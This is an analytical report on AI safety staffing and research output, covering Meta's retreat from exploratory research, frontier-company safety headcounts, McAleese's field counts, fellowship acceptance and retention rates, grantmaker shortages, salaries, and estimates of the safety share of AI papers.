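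In 2024 Meta put FAIR under its chief product officer. People familiar with the matter said that FAIR then lost computing power to the group building Meta's Llama models and AI assistant, and that many of its researchers moved to that group or left the company. Work with no obvious effect on Meta's main business, such as using AI to improve drug therapies, became a lower priority. In early 2025 Meta eliminated the job of a director who helped manage FAIR's computing, as part of a 5% cut across the company. FAIR's head, Joelle Pineau, left that May.

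Meta said its commitment to FAIR "remains strong", and Pineau said exploratory research still had strong support. The company replaced her with Rob Fergus, one of FAIR's founders. In October 2025, however, it cut about 600 jobs across its AI division. Only some of these jobs were at FAIR, and others were in product and infrastructure teams. The company spared the newer group building its most advanced models. Its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, told staff that smaller teams would make decisions faster.

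CNBC, like the Financial Times, relied heavily on former employees, but Meta's changes to FAIR's management and its later job cuts support their account. FAIR was never mainly a safety group, though. Its decline shows that Meta gave up exploratory research for products. Even some Meta employees doubted that this was good for business, and former employees said they feared Meta would become less able to make its own breakthroughs. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong, cheaply trained model in January 2025, Meta adopted some of its methods.

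### New safety jobs

Some safety work has grown. *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that Anthropic was recruiting analysts to stop its models from helping anyone build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI told CNBC in 2025 that it had put more people and computing power into safety testing, and it has since added expensive monitoring of its most capable models.

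OpenAI made its 2025 statement in response to reports that it had cut safety testing time from months to days. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said that testing had become more efficient. That may well be true, but METR, a research group that tests models for OpenAI, said it had less time with two new models than with earlier ones and could not robustly assess their capabilities. A company that releases models more often can increase its total spending on tests and still examine each model less thoroughly.

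Most of these additions also protect current or upcoming products, so a company could double its safety staff while its long-term safety research stayed the same size.

### Do products pay for research?

Frontier AI companies argue that selling products helps their research. Chen said that putting models into use gives researchers faster feedback. Product revenue also pays for computing. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was well above its spending on research and development, and Mowshowitz puts its cash flow for those six months at $3.9 billion. Hiring a salesperson at Anthropic may therefore lead to more research than hiring a researcher would. Some investors will fund a company with no product, as they did with Safe Superintelligence, but that money can run out if results come slowly.

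The argument is stronger for research in general than for safety. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's stock market filing as saying that its core business plan is to build AI that improves AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Much of the money from sales could go to that race. Even at Anthropic, which presents itself as unusually careful, chief executive Dario Amodei has admitted that balancing safety with profits is a struggle (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*).

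Money from an established business seems to help companies explore more widely. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) found in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* that the technology giants Alibaba and ByteDance were hiring for a wide range of projects, including robots and wearable devices, while start-ups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot mostly stuck to language models. Z.ai was an exception among the start-ups, with a small unit for new research directions such as different model architectures. But a rich company can still decide that exploratory research isn't worth the money. Meta's advertising business was highly profitable throughout the years when it cut back FAIR.

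## How many people work on AI safety?

In the most detailed count, Stephen McAleese estimated that the AI safety field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in September 2025, up from his estimate of about 400 in 2022. Two half-time workers count as one FTE. He estimated that about 600 did technical work, such as interpretability or testing models, and the other 500 worked on governance, policy and advocacy. The true total is probably higher, because his lists omit many university researchers and perhaps most of the safety staff at frontier AI companies.

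### How McAleese counted

For the 2022 count, McAleese defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, which excludes problems such as biased algorithms and unsafe self-driving cars. He listed organisations and estimated how many full-time researchers each had, using staff pages, conversations with employees, author lists on published work and LinkedIn. He then added 80 technical researchers who didn't work at any listed organisation, such as independent researchers and people on training programmes. This gave him 277 technical and 86 non-technical researchers, which he rounded to 300 and 100.

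In 2025 he used Gemini Deep Research, a Google AI tool, to find organisations, and then checked their websites himself. He described each staffing figure as an intuitive guess based on the team page, LinkedIn and what the organisation had produced. The technical list had 70 entries and totalled 620 FTEs, excluding organisations that had closed. The non-technical list had 45 entries and 489 FTEs.

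Apart Research appears twice in the technical list, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. When a reader pointed this out, McAleese said it was a mistake and promised to remove a row. The correction would change the total only slightly, leaving it between 580 and 610.

McAleese estimated growth by adding up the FTEs at the organisations that existed in each year since 2010 and fitting an exponential curve to the totals. The curve rises by 21% a year, so the technical field doubles about every three and a half years. The number of technical organisations rises by 24% a year.

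McAleese had no staffing figures for earlier years, so his method assumes that every organisation had always been its present size. He counts 30 safety staff at Google DeepMind, for example, in every year from 2010. Five entries dated to 2016, including OpenAI, take the total from 56 to 108 FTEs. A reader who had been around the field in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing this kind of research, and McAleese agreed that his figure of about 50 was too high. Overstating the early totals makes later growth look slower than it was.

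### Who is missing from the count?

The most important criticism, from a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, was that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations rather than people doing AI safety work. Plenty of academics work on safety without using the label or belonging to a safety group. McAleese listed 10 technical FTEs at the Berkeley centre, but the researcher put the number at about 18. He also said that many Chinese groups were missing, including some that explicitly describe their work as AI safety.

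McAleese accepted the main criticism. He said his count would miss, for example, a language model researcher who splits their time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods. He said he might add an "other" category for such people and asked readers to send him the names of missing organisations.

Some entries are too high. The list gave 25 FTEs to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which studies AI ethics and the humanities as well as advanced AI. Someone who works there guessed that perhaps a quarter of that work was relevant, or about six FTEs. McAleese said he had tried to guess the relevant fraction at each organisation and offered to lower the centre's figure. The figure for the European AI Office, the largest non-technical entry with 50 FTEs, is probably also too high, since the office enforces a law that covers much more than severe risks from advanced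 AI.

The Berkeley researcher expected the missing people to outnumber the wrongly included ones, and that seems right for technical work. Another reader noticed that McAleese had raised his figures for past years, with the 2016 count going from under 50 technical researchers to over 100. The reader concluded that the 2025 count might be 50–100% too low, which would mean 900–1,200 technical FTEs instead of 600. But this argument is weaker than it looks, because much of the revision came from the assumption that organisations had always been their present size, and little of it from finding people McAleese had overlooked.

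### How fast has the field grown?

McAleese's figures support several growth rates for technical safety staff.

| Calculation | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| His 2022 model, in which each organisation grows steadily from nothing | 28% |
| His 2025 curve, in which each organisation has always been its present size | 21% |
| Rounded totals, from 300 in 2022 to 600 in 2025 | 26% |
| Unrounded totals, from 277 to 620 | 31% |
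| Unrounded totals, leaving out the 80 people outside listed organisations in 2022 | 47% |

The 26% annual growth rate comes from doubling in three years, since 2^(1/3) is about 1.26. It depends only on the two totals, so it doesn't require guessing what happened before 2022. But the two lists were compiled differently. The 2022 count includes 80 people from outside the listed organisations and the 2025 count has no such category, which makes growth look too slow. The last row of the table overcorrects for this, because some of those 80 were in training programmes that have their own entries in 2025. Growth also looks too fast because the 2025 list adds organisations that McAleese had missed the first time, such as the Stanford Center for AI Safety, founded in 2018.

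Growth of 25–35% a year seems a reasonable estimate, but the starting figure is very uncertain. McAleese's 95% range for the number of technical researchers in 2022 was 99 to 558. The field had grown sixfold by 2025 if the true number was 99, but had barely grown if it was 558.

The growth in non-technical work is harder to believe. Going from 100 to 500 in three years would mean growth of 71% a year. But ten organisations on the 2025 list, with 107 of its 489 FTEs, existed before 2022 and were missing from the earlier table. McAleese also seems to have changed what he was counting. In 2022 he counted researchers and deleted two organisations because they didn't seem to have any full-time ones, while the 2025 list includes campaign groups such as Pause AI, with 20 FTEs. Governance work has certainly expanded, because several governments have set up AI safety bodies since 2022, but probably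 not fivefold.

There doesn't seem to be a comparable count for 2026. A review of AI safety hiring that spring included a reliable estimate of the number of full-time workers in its list of things someone should publish. If the number of technical staff kept growing at 21–31% a year, it would have reached about 730–790 by September 2026. That could easily be too low after such a large rise in funding, although organisations need time to hire people with new grants.

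### Safety staff at the frontier companies

In March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson estimated how many people work on safety at AI companies in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026). She counted about 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees, according to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column on a news digest site. Olson called her figures "a rough estimate".

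Mentat reports that Olson didn't define a safety role or explain the counting method in the column. Mentat also lists roughly 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. If Olson used those numbers, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had about 170 between them.

McAleese's technical figures for the same companies are much lower.

| Company | McAleese, 2022 (95% range) | McAleese, 2025 | Olson, March 2026 |
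|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20 (5–50) | 15 | about 200 |
| Google DeepMind | 20 (5–60) | 30 | about 170, with Anthropic |
| Anthropic | 15 (5–40) | 40 | included above |
| xAI | not listed | not listed | 2 or 3 |
| **Total** | **55** | **85** | **about 373** |

Olson's total is more than four times McAleese's 85, partly because McAleese's figure covers only technical work. McAleese also listed 20 governance staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and including them raises his total to 105 and lowers the ratio to about three and a half. He had no governance entry for Anthropic. A reader criticised the omission, and he said he would fix it.

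Different definitions probably explain most of the remaining gap. McAleese counted teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability, and estimated their size partly from the companies' research agendas and publications. That method would miss people who test models before release, block dangerous requests or investigate misuse, since much of their work is never published. Olson may have included them. Including trust and safety roles in the May 2026 count of job adverts makes Anthropic's safety hiring look 3.7 times as large, and nearly the whole gap could come from including such roles in a count of staff.

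The six months between the two counts matter less. At a growth rate of 21–31% a year, 85 people would have become 93–97 by March. Even if safety teams had been growing fast enough to triple in a year, as Anthropic's whole workforce did, the count would have reached only about 150 by then.

McAleese's figures also seem too low by his own definition. One reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30, and another was surprised by how small the Anthropic and DeepMind numbers were. McAleese replied that he could be underestimating teams that had grown quickly, and that he would miss staff who worked on safety only some of the time.

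The largest disagreement is over OpenAI, which accounts for nearly two thirds of the difference between 85 and 373. Some evidence supports a small number if safety work is defined narrowly. In August 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a former researcher's claim that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left. This is consistent with McAleese's OpenAI figure, which fell from 20 to 15 while his figures for the other two companies rose. So OpenAI could plausibly have had about 200 people in safety jobs of all kinds, but a few dozen at most studying how to control much more capable systems.

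McAleese's estimate for the whole field would rise from about 1,100 people to nearly 1,400 if it used Olson's count of 373 company staff instead of 105. Whether that substitution makes sense for counting only long-term safety researchers depends on which jobs Olson included.

### Have safety staff grown faster than AI staff?

Safety staff at the frontier companies have almost certainly grown more slowly than total staff. Pasricha reported in *Pro Weekly* that OpenAI grew from 375 employees in February 2023 to 770 later that year, while Anthropic grew from 85 to 300. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), a commentary on Olson's column, put OpenAI at about 4,500 employees by March 2026, which is a twelvefold increase in about three years. By McAleese's count, technical safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic grew by only 55% between 2022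 and 2025, or about 16% a year.

Anthropic's recent size is hard to establish. Intelligibberish gives about 1,500 employees in March 2026, the technology news site The Information gives about 3,000 in May, and Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* (2026) gives about 5,000 in June. Anthropic was growing fast but is unlikely to have more than tripled in three months, so at least one of these figures is probably wrong or out of date. The uncertainty doesn't change Olson's percentage much. If her total included 1,500 people for Anthropic and the real number was 3,000, the safety share would fall from 3.4% to about 3%.

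How far safety's share of OpenAI's staff has fallen depends on who counts as safety staff. McAleese estimated that OpenAI had 20 technical safety researchers in 2022, about 5% of the 375 people it employed early the next year, and 15 in 2025, about 0.5% of roughly 3,000. If OpenAI had 200 safety staff in March 2026, they made up 4.4% of its employees, but that count is broader than the one behind the 5% figure. Adding the ten governance staff McAleese estimated for 2022 would raise the earlier share to 8%, and a count as broad as Olson's might raise it further.

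The share at Anthropic has probably fallen too. McAleese estimated that Anthropic had 15 technical safety researchers in 2022, or about 18% of the 85 people it employed at the start of 2023. Olson counted 170 safety staff at Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined. Even if all of them had worked at Anthropic, they would have been only 11% of 1,500 employees, the lowest of the headcounts for 2026. But McAleese had low confidence in his 2022 figure, and at the bottom of his range the starting share would have been 6%.

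Some of the fall probably reflects the hiring of sales and support staff. Comparing safety researchers with other researchers would avoid that problem, but the companies don't publish those numbers.

Safety staffing has kept up better with AI research as a whole. One reader of McAleese's count estimated that the field working on AI capabilities was growing by 30–40% a year, based partly on the number of machine learning papers, which had roughly doubled every two years (41% a year). Technical safety staff grew by perhaps 25–35% a year, so they may have kept pace or fallen slightly behind. McAleese's combined total, which includes governance, grew by about 40% a year, but changes in his non-technical list inflate that figure.

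Safety researchers remain a tiny minority on any of these measures. In 2022 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated that more than 100,000 researchers worked on AI capabilities and about 100 on technical safety. McAleese thought the first figure was far too high, because he would count only people who improve the most advanced systems. He still thought these people almost certainly outnumbered safety researchers.

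According to Intelligibberish, OpenAI planned to have 8,000 employees by the end of 2026, hiring mainly for product development, engineering, research and sales. If it had 200 safety staff in March, it would need about 355 by December to keep their share of the workforce the same.

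## Why is it hard to turn safety funding into staff?

A funder can approve a grant in weeks, but the people who would do the work may need years of training. AI safety organisations get far more applications than they can read carefully, yet some of their jobs stay open for months. The shortage is mostly of experienced people who can supervise junior researchers, run a growing organisation or judge grant proposals.

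### From course to fellowship

Newcomers often start with an introductory course, such as those from BlueDot Impact or the Center for AI Safety. According to a commenter on *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised*, they usually then apply for paid fellowships in case they get in straight away, fall back on less competitive unpaid projects such as SPAR and AI Safety Camp, and try the paid fellowships again. A fellowship is typically a few months of supervised research. In summer 2026 MATS, one of the best-known programmes, offered 12 weeks with a mentor, a $15,000 stipend, housing and $12,000 for computing.

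Competition for AI safety fellowships has become much tougher. *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* reports that MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 but only 4.3% in summer 2025. The 2025 rate was about 7% among applicants who completed every stage. For summer 2026, MATS made about 120 offers to roughly 2,200 applicants (5.5%). A spring 2026 review of the field's hiring needs puts acceptance rates below 3% for many fellowships, based on the reviewer's own unpublished research.

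These acceptance rates make it look harder to get in than it is, because people apply to several programmes. If 1,000 people all apply to the same ten fellowships, each with 30 places, every fellowship accepts 3% of its applicants, but 30% of the people get a place if nobody takes two. Applying widely takes a lot of time, though. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), one applicant recorded spending 22 hours on a single MATS application.

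The spring review projected that 2,000–2,500 research fellows would finish their programmes in 2026, about twice as many people as McAleese counted in the whole field in 2025. Some will return to university or do another fellowship, so they won't all look for jobs at once. But even if the field grew by 30% a year, it would add only about 330 jobs.

### How many fellows stay?

MATS says that about 80% of its 446 past fellows now work directly in AI safety or security. Another analysis found a similar figure across nine programmes, but both figures are weak evidence.

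*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, Gil and colleagues, 2024) reported an earlier MATS survey in which 78% of respondents said they worked on alignment. Only 72 people, or 46% of alumni, answered, so about 56 of roughly 157 alumni said they did this work. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others worked on alignment, to 90%, if all of them did.

MATS's 2025 survey is even harder to interpret. It had 123 respondents, and MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply. MATS also reports 94% of one cohort at AI safety organisations and 100% at frontier companies, so either the categories overlap or the results contain a coding error.

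The 80% retention figure for nine programmes comes from *Where do AI safety fellows go*, which used 647 LinkedIn profiles, estimated to cover a third to a half of all alumni. The profiles included current fellows, and the author used AI tools and subjective judgement to decide who worked in AI safety. People who leave the field may be less likely to list a safety fellowship on LinkedIn, which would make retention look too high. The author described the 80% as a rough indication, and it is probably best treated as an upper estimate.

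Even an accurate figure wouldn't show how many fellows would have entered the field anyway.

### Why jobs stay open

In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly about technical work. They said a senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before quality suffers. Organisations therefore look for people who need little supervision, and they rely heavily on recommendations from researchers they trust. This makes it hard for a promising outsider to get a first job.

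More money doesn't quickly increase the number of junior researchers an organisation can supervise. If it has five senior researchers who can each supervise three juniors, it has room for 15, however large its next grant is.

Job adverts fit this account. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) looked at 69 openings at eight AI safety organisations in June. It classed 46% as explicitly senior and 6% as open to people early in their careers. Nearly half gave no clear indication of level, so the share of entry-level jobs may be higher.

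AI may make the shortage worse. Managers told MATS that senior engineers get much more out of AI coding tools, because juniors often accept badly designed code. They expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. Hiring fewer juniors may be sensible for each organisation, but if they all do it, there will be fewer senior researchers later.

MATS's *Summer 2025* records 115 applications from prospective mentors, so people are willing to supervise, but the programme used only 57 mentors, for 98 fellows. MATS might have taken more fellows if it had set lower standards for mentors, though supervision might have been worse.

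The evidence on managers and operations staff is more mixed. BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Needs Generalists* says that research adverts attract dozens of qualified applicants, while adverts for other jobs often attract only a few. But *New talent is coming to AI safety*, which draws on 25 interviews, mentions an organisation that received 670 applications for one special projects job.

Both accounts could be true. Employers often want someone who has run a large operation and knows AI safety well, but most experienced managers come from outside the field, and most people who know the field are young. Training programmes have also concentrated on researchers, although MATS added a track for founders and field-builders in autumn 2026. MATS needs such people itself. Its August job advert, *Recruiting Lead*, describes plans to double the team and fill more than 40 jobs a year.

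Slow and cautious hiring is probably part of the problem too. One manager in the 25 interviews routinely found at least 20 people per round who seemed immediately qualified. One applicant went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Some employers would rather leave a post empty than risk a bad hire. Complaints were more likely in this sample because most interviewees were trying to enter the field, and many had responded to an earlier article about how hard that is. Still, a shortage of talent doesn't explain why an employer with 20 qualified candidates would take months to hire one.

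### The shortage of grantmakers

The spring review cites an estimate of only 30–60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide. In a May 2026 recruitment post, Coefficient Giving said that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and that if it hired one fewer, that money would usually sit in an account for another year. Coefficient Giving often hired fewer people than planned, and it extended the deadline for that round because too few people had applied.

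A commenter on the post doubted this. He named five established organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million, and pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's temporary evaluators direct millions of dollars after a month or two of work. He argued that if that was easy, Coefficient should be able to do it too.

The post's author replied that some organisations that could use more money were waiting for Coefficient's staff to assess them, while others wanted to depend less on Coefficient or had plans that fell below its funding bar. New grantmakers would also spend much of their time planning new organisations and finding founders for them, which takes far more work per dollar than assessing applications. This explains well why new organisations need more grantmakers, but it is less convincing for established ones, since Coefficient chooses where to set its bar.

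A colleague had suggested that grantmakers need about six years of experience, but the author told the commenter that recent graduates had done well in general grantmaking jobs. Coefficient could still take on only so many graduates before it needed more managers, which is the same problem that research organisations have.

### What employers advertise for

The 80,000 Hours job board listed 3,654 AI safety and security jobs between March 2023 and March 2026. A 2026 analysis counted the tags that mark each advert's most important skills. Research appeared on 43% of adverts, policy on 24%, software engineering on 21%, and operations and information security on 19% each. The operations figure is probably too high, because that tag also covered strategy until mid-2024.

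| Employer | Adverts | Most common skills |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 229 | Research 86%, policy 22%, information security 20% |
| Public institutions | 386 | Policy 55%, research 48%, software engineering 24% |
| AI companies | 645 | Information security 49%, software engineering 39%, research 37% |
| Nonprofits | 440 | Research 47%, policy 30%, outreach 21% |

The other 1,954 adverts, more than half, came from employers that the analysis didn't classify. The UK's AI Security Institute posted 215 of the 386 adverts from public institutions, so most of that row comes from one employer. Among 349 leadership jobs of all kinds, 52% listed management skills and only 9% listed research.

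80,000 Hours lists jobs that it thinks could do a lot of good, which makes the results hard to interpret. Its security listings could mean that companies badly need security staff, or that 80,000 Hours considers those jobs especially worth listing. The board also misses jobs that employers fill privately, which probably include many senior ones. Research is the skill employers ask for most, but that doesn't mean it is scarce, since by BlueDot's account it also has the most qualified applicants.

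The founder of an AI safety jobs site argues that hiring has moved towards model evaluation and red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). This is plausible, since governments have set up institutes to test models and companies have added safety tests, but the founder gives no counts. The 80,000 Hours analysis has no tag for evaluation and combines three years of adverts, so it can't show a trend. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) found 32 openings at Anthropic for jobs preventing dangerous uses of AI, but the count covers one month, and many of those jobs involve enforcing rules on users.

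### Pay and new PhDs

Frontier AI companies pay very well for safety work. In July 2026 Anthropic was offering misuse analysts salaries in the mid to upper $200,000s, and OpenAI was offering a researcher on biological and chemical risks $295,000–445,000. A more senior OpenAI job in the same area paid at least $460,000 plus equity, according to Upstarts Media. Some nontechnical jobs also pay well. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $345,000 Job Comes With A Unique Mission* describes a post on AI and the rule of law that paid $295,000–345,000.

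There doesn't seem to be a matching survey of pay at safety nonprofits and universities, so the size of the pay gap is uncertain. MATS's autumn 2026 stipend of $5,000 a month would come to $60,000 over a year, but it is for trainees, who also get free housing and meals. A nonprofit that has to match company salaries can hire fewer people with each grant. Before other costs, $3 million covers 10 people for a year at $300,000 each, or 20 at $150,000.

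Most people who finish a PhD in AI take jobs in industry. According to Stanford HAI, 288 new AI PhDs in the US and Canada went into industry in 2024, 145 into academia and nine into government, compared with 280, 79 and three in 2022. Industry's share of the three sectors fell from 77% to 65%, and academia took most of the additional graduates. These figures don't cover established academics, and one forum commenter has complained that many of those willing to supervise safety PhDs are leaving for companies.

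The claim that under 1% of new AI PhDs enter safety may be a misremembered figure about government jobs. The Next Web article *Anthropic's job ads read like a threat assessment* says fewer than one in a hundred go into government. That was true in 2021, at 0.7%, but the share had reached 2% by 2024. The survey behind these numbers has no category for safety. It counts a new PhD who joins Google DeepMind's safety team as industry, and one who studies interpretability at a university as academia.

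The claimed figure also looks too low for safety. It would mean at most four of these graduates a year entered a field that has been adding more than 100 technical staff a year, although many of those staff trained abroad or don't have a PhD in AI.

### Should safety researchers join AI companies?

The best argument for joining a frontier AI company is that, according to MATS's interviewees, outsiders cannot study how to put safety methods into commercial models. This work involves reducing harmful answers without making the model worse at following instructions, writing code or getting facts right. But companies mostly fill these jobs with their own engineers, so a safety researcher who joins to do this work may not get to do it. Researchers can also do plenty of other safety work outside the companies, including policy analysis.

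The main argument against joining an AI company is the loss of independence. Employees with shares gain when the company's value rises, so they may find it harder to criticise a release or call for a slowdown. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested. He told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still had a financial interest in AI through his equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. He hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared that pressure to race would lead companies to skip steps in overseeing their models.

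Anthropic seems aware of the conflict. In another Axios *Scoop* (2026), one applicant recalled an interviewer asking how they would feel if the company gave up AI for safety reasons and its stock became worthless. The question may discourage people who mainly want to get rich, but it doesn't change the incentives of those who join.

Companies don't seem to be taking most of the field's new researchers. In the data on nine fellowships, most alumni still in AI safety worked at nonprofits, and the author estimated that about 4.5% of alumni worked at frontier companies outside the safety teams. Losing senior researchers may do more damage, because nonprofits need them as supervisors. Some still train outsiders after they move to companies. Researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI mentor MATS fellows, and OpenAI started its own safety fellowship in September 2026. But companies also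 recruit through their own programmes, and more than 40% of Anthropic's first group of fellows went on to work there full-time.

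## What share of AI papers concerns safety?

About 2% of AI research between 2018 and 2023 concerned safety under a broad definition, as did 8.3% of papers at two leading machine learning conferences in 2026 under a narrower one. The figures differ mostly because they cover different years. Paper counts are a useful check on headcounts because they include academics who work on safety outside safety organisations, whom McAleese's staff count mostly missed.

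### The Emerging Technology Observatory's estimate

Safety made up only about 2% of AI research in 2018–2023, according to *Still a drop in the bucket*, a report by Georgetown's ETO. This is the broadest estimate, drawing on a database of more than 280 million scholarly articles. It puts the number of AI safety articles at about 45,000. Annual output grew by 312% from 2018 to 2023, but safety's share remained small because the rest of the field was growing too. An earlier edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, gave about 30,000 articles for 2017–2022, growth of 315% and the same 2% share.

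ETO defines safety research as work on getting AI systems to do their job in the real world with few harmful side effects. This includes keeping AI in line with human values, stopping a driverless car from killing people, and preventing a credit-scoring program from discriminating illegally. Prominent clusters of safety research in ETO's earlier edition included gender bias and data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the examples a model learns from. The definition leaves out research agendas and most policy research. It would also exclude an article on how widespread AI might eventually destabilise governments, because the effect is too indirect. ETO's total therefore includes a lot of near-term work and misses some long-term work.

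ETO's staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labelled each one as safety or not. They then wrote 83 rules, most of them searches for particular words, phrases or dates, and used them to label a larger set of articles automatically. A statistical model learned from those labels and classified the whole database. According to ETO's *Documentation* for the database, 73.1% of the test articles that the model labelled as safety were also safety by the human labels (its precision), and the model found 79.8% of the safety articles in the test (its recall).

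These two errors push the total in opposite directions. A correction for both would be:

45,000 × 0.731 ÷ 0.798 ≈ 41,000

That is close to the original figure, but it depends on the model doing as well on the whole database as it did on the test. The labelled articles came partly from safety conferences and workshops, so safety articles were probably much more common among them than in AI research generally. If 45,000 articles are 2% of AI research, the total is about 2.2 million, and wrongly flagging just 1% of the others would produce about 22,000 false positives. People also disagree about what counts as a safety article. Two readers who labelled the same 256 articles agreed on only 75% of them.

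ETO has since moved its figures forward to 2019–2024.

| Country | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | Growth, 2019–2024 | Share of all safety articles | Share of the most-cited tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 21% | 30% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 12% | 16% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 5% | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 4% | 6% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 4% | 2% |

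If 11,829 articles are 21% of all AI safety articles, the total is about 56,000. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* counts nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, roughly 10% of AI research, which implies about 2 million AI articles. Safety's share would then be about 2.8%. The older figure of 2% is rounded, and ETO has improved its database since, so the real rise may be smaller than these figures suggest.

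The American share of safety articles was 40% in the first edition, 30% in the second and 21% in the third. Some of that fall must come from changes in the data. In the second edition, 30% of 45,000 articles is 13,500 American articles for 2018–2023, but the third edition has only 11,829 for 2019–2024. American output was growing, so the later period should have had more. ETO probably changed how it identifies authors' employers.

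All the country shares are also too low, because many articles don't list where their authors work. China's share is especially uncertain because ETO leaves out articles without an English title or abstract, according to its *Documentation* for the Research Almanac, the site where it publishes these figures.

### Three conferences since 2019

A 2026 study measured the share of papers about safety at the three best-known machine learning conferences: the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). These conferences accept 20% to 30% of submissions. The study used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers they had accepted since 2019.

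The model put each paper in one of four classes: AI safety, which covers frontier models and misalignment; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. Only the first class counts as safety. ETO would count a paper on bias in hiring software as safety research, but in this study it would fall under ethics and fairness.

| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Other papers | Safety share |
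|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 2,692 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 3,643 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 4,643 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 4,950 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 6,518 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 8,535 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 11,505 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 11,979 | 999 | 10,980 | 8.3% |

The totals of accepted papers look reliable, because *Whose Safety?* (2026), a separate study of ten conferences, reports the same combined totals for these three conferences in 2020, 2022 and 2023.

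The 2026 row covers only ICLR and ICML, because NeurIPS had not yet taken place. The share is still comparable with earlier years, since the three conferences have had similar safety shares, but the number of safety papers is too low for a full year. *Whose Safety?* counts 5,286 papers at NeurIPS in 2025. If NeurIPS accepted as many in 2026 and 8.3% were about safety, the year's total would rise by about 440, to around 1,440 safety papers.

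Between 2019 and 2026, the number of safety papers a year at the conferences rose by 990, while the number of other papers rose by about 8,300. Safety's share still rose from 0.3% to 8.3%, because safety papers started from almost nothing and multiplied by 111, while other papers multiplied by about four. The gap between the two also grew, from about 2,700 papers a year to about 10,000, so someone could argue either that safety is catching up or that it is falling behind. The share is the better measure of how researchers divide their attention. The other papers include work on truthfulness and fairness, so the increase of 8,300 was not all research on capabilities.

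The steepest rise came between 2023 and 2024, when the number of safety papers more than tripled while the total number of papers grew by about a third. The timing fits the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which gave academics a capable chatbot to attack and study and gave people a reason to care about the results. The study didn't test that explanation.

It also gives no error rate for the language model, although it publishes the model's reasoning for every paper. The 2019 figures allow a rough estimate. The model labelled nine of that year's 2,701 papers as safety, so even if all nine were mistakes, it wrongly labelled only 0.33% of papers. At that rate, about 40 of the 999 papers it labelled as safety in 2026 would be mistakes. The true number could be higher, because an ordinary 2026 paper on language models looks more like safety research than an ordinary 2019 paper on recognising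 images. But such mistakes would have to be many times more common than in 2019 to explain the growth.

A bigger problem is that the 2019 count is only nine papers. If the model missed another nine that year, the growth in safety papers since then would be half as large. The share has still risen about twelvefold since 2021, when there were 31 safety papers, compared with twenty-fivefold since 2019.

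### Why 2% and 8.3% can both be right

ETO uses the broader of the two definitions of safety, so its share should be higher, and it is when both counts cover similar years.

| Period | ETO | Three conferences |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–2023 (conferences from 2019) | about 2% | 0.9% |
| 2019–2024 | about 2.8% | 1.9% |
| 2026 | no figure | 8.3% |

Of the 22,661 conference papers from 2019–2023, 215 were on safety. About 91% of the safety papers in the conference study date from 2024 or later, after the period ETO's 2% covers. An ETO figure for 2026 alone would probably be well above 2%, though it might not reach 8.3%.

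The two counts also cover different kinds of publication. ETO includes journal articles and preprints (papers posted online before peer review) as well as conference papers, and much of that work applies AI to other fields. A hospital study that uses AI to read scans adds to ETO's count, but would be unlikely to appear at ICML.

In a third count, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* found that 6,442 of 102,329 papers from 2020–2025 (6.3%) were on safety or ethics, and 2,874 (2.8%) were purely about safety. These shares can change a lot depending on which conferences are included. Safety and ethics together made up 6.7% of papers at NeurIPS but 4.1% at the conferences on language processing. Three small specialist conferences on ethics, fairness and trustworthy machine learning supplied 1.6% of all the papers but 23% of those on safety or ethics.

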